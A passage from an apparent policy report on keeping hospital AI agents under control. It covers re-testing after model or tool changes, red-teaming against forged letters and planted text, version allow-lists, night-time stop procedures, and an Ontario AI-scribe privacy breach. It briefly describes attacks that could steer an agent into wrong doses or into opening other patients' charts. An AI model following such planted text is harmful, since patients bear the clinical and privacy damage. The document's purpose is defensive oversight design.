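A hospital's approval should name the exact configuration tested, including the model version, instructions, tools, data sources and permitted uses. When one of these changes, the approval should lapse for whatever the change affects. Otherwise, the agent keeps its access until someone notices the change and objects.

| Event | Why the old evidence no longer suffices | What to repeat before restoring access |
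|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The new model may follow attacks that the old one resisted | Document, memory and clinical accuracy tests |
| New instructions | They may weaken a refusal or change when the agent pauses | The same tests, starting with those closest to the change |
| New tool | An attacker may have a new action to aim for | Permission checks, and attacks that try to misuse the tool |
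| New data source | Other people may be able to plant text | Attacks through that source |
| New ward or use | The patients, documents and worst outcomes differ | The threat model, then any tests it calls for |
| Security incident | A control failed, or testers missed a route | The attack that succeeded, with variations, and the original tests |

The EHR's block on opening another patient's chart should not depend on the model, but testers can recheck it in minutes and should do so after every change. The tests with forged letters take longer, because showing that possibly fatal attacks succeed no more than 1% of the time requires at least 381 trials without a success for each new model. Automation makes this manageable, and a vendor that releases a new model every month should help pay for the testing.

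Keeping an old version would spare a hospital much of this work, but that version may contain security flaws that the vendor has since fixed, and vendors eventually retire old models. The Council recommends sorting updates by their effect. Changes that may alter clinical output need a full review, while staff can approve routine patches under delegated authority. Before a larger change, the hospital can run the new version in "shadow mode", where it processes current cases but its output does not reach the ward.

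#### Notice of updates

A hospital needs to know when the model has changed to reassess the agent's access. The Council's guide asks for advance notice of material model updates, but separately allows vendors to report changes of underlying model provider "within 30 days". A vendor could argue that replacing one company's model with another's is a supply chain change, and tell the hospital a month after the new model began reading charts. The contract should require advance notice of any change of model and let the hospital postpone or reverse it.

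As a second check, the agent's control software can record the model version with each request and block any version that is not on the approved list. This works only if the supplier gives each version an accurate identifier.

Approvals should also expire even if nothing is known to have changed, because attackers learn new methods. For high-risk and critical systems, the Council recommends red teaming before deployment, after material updates, and at least once a year.

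### A stop procedure that works at night

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave work unfinished. For example, a pharmacist might notice overnight that a discharge agent has drafted the wrong anticoagulant dose for three patients. At that point, the agent is still preparing the morning's discharges, and some drafts are waiting for signatures.

The hospital first has to revoke the agent's credential so that it cannot make another call. It then has to hold the unsigned drafts, because a physician who doesn't know about the problem could still sign one. It should preserve the logs, the model version and the agent's memory before anyone tries to fix the problem. Clinicians have to find out which patients were already discharged using the agent's drafts, and phone them if necessary. Meanwhile, the ward has to prepare discharges by hand.

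The Council wants hospitals to assign these jobs to specific roles and test containment at least once a year. It also recommends that staff practice the manual procedure every year, since they may forget how to do work that the agent usually does. A useful drill would start the agent on fictional patients, stop it midway, and measure the time from the stop to the agent's last tool call. The drill should also check that nobody can sign the held drafts.

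The guide calls for several people to authorise high-impact uses of the control that disables an agent. This prevents an intruder or an angry employee from shutting down a service that patients need, but it could delay an urgent stop at night. It would be better to let the senior person on duty pause the agent without a second approval, and to require two people to restart it. This is safe only if the ward can manage without the agent, which is another reason for staff to practise working without it.

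The agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the gateway could suspend the discharge agent after it tries three times to open another patient's chart. An attacker might deliberately trigger a suspension to disrupt the ward, so staff need a quick way to investigate and restore service.

Before the agent goes back into service, the Council requires the hospital to find and fix the root cause, retest the model, including on data from the period of the incident, and review the care of affected patients. It also recommends reassessing the agent's risk tier. If a forged letter led to a dose change, resetting the agent's password would not justify restoring its access.

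### Access that outlived its purpose in Ontario

The AI note-taking incident at an Ontario hospital shows how access can remain after the reason for granting it has ended. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) gives the most detailed account.

A physician left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of a recurring meeting about liver patients did not remove him from the invitation. He had used his personal email address for the meeting, contrary to hospital policy. In September 2024, he installed the transcription tool Otter.ai on his own device. The tool found the meeting in his personal calendar and joined it on 23 September without notice. Its transcript included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital learned of the recording when the tool emailed a summary and a link to the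 transcript after the meeting.

The hospital had never approved the tool, so a review of approved AI products would not have caught it. The physician had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but the training did not cover AI tools. When he left, the hospital could have checked the meeting invitation and removed him. Even if it had missed him, a host who admitted each participant by hand could have kept the tool out. The commissioner's office recommended auditing the hospital's procedures for departing staff and requiring virtual lobbies for meetings about patients.

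The hospital's own technical fix was weaker. It set its firewall to block AI transcription tools on site, but this probably would not have stopped a tool connected to the account of someone who had left the hospital. The equivalent mistake with the discharge agent would be to block a vendor's website but leave its old EHR credential active.

Credentials that expire after each discharge limit only some of an agent's access. The agent can also keep access to a shared mailbox, a calendar or a folder of guidelines, or hold a standing permission from another agent. The hospital should give each of these an owner and an end date. Access should stop when the owner leaves or the project ends, unless someone renews it.

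Ending access does not recover information that has already been disclosed. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario concluded that the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly. When a hospital retires the discharge agent, the supplier may still hold text from patients' charts, so the contract should let the hospital demand deletion directly and require the supplier to confirm it in writing.
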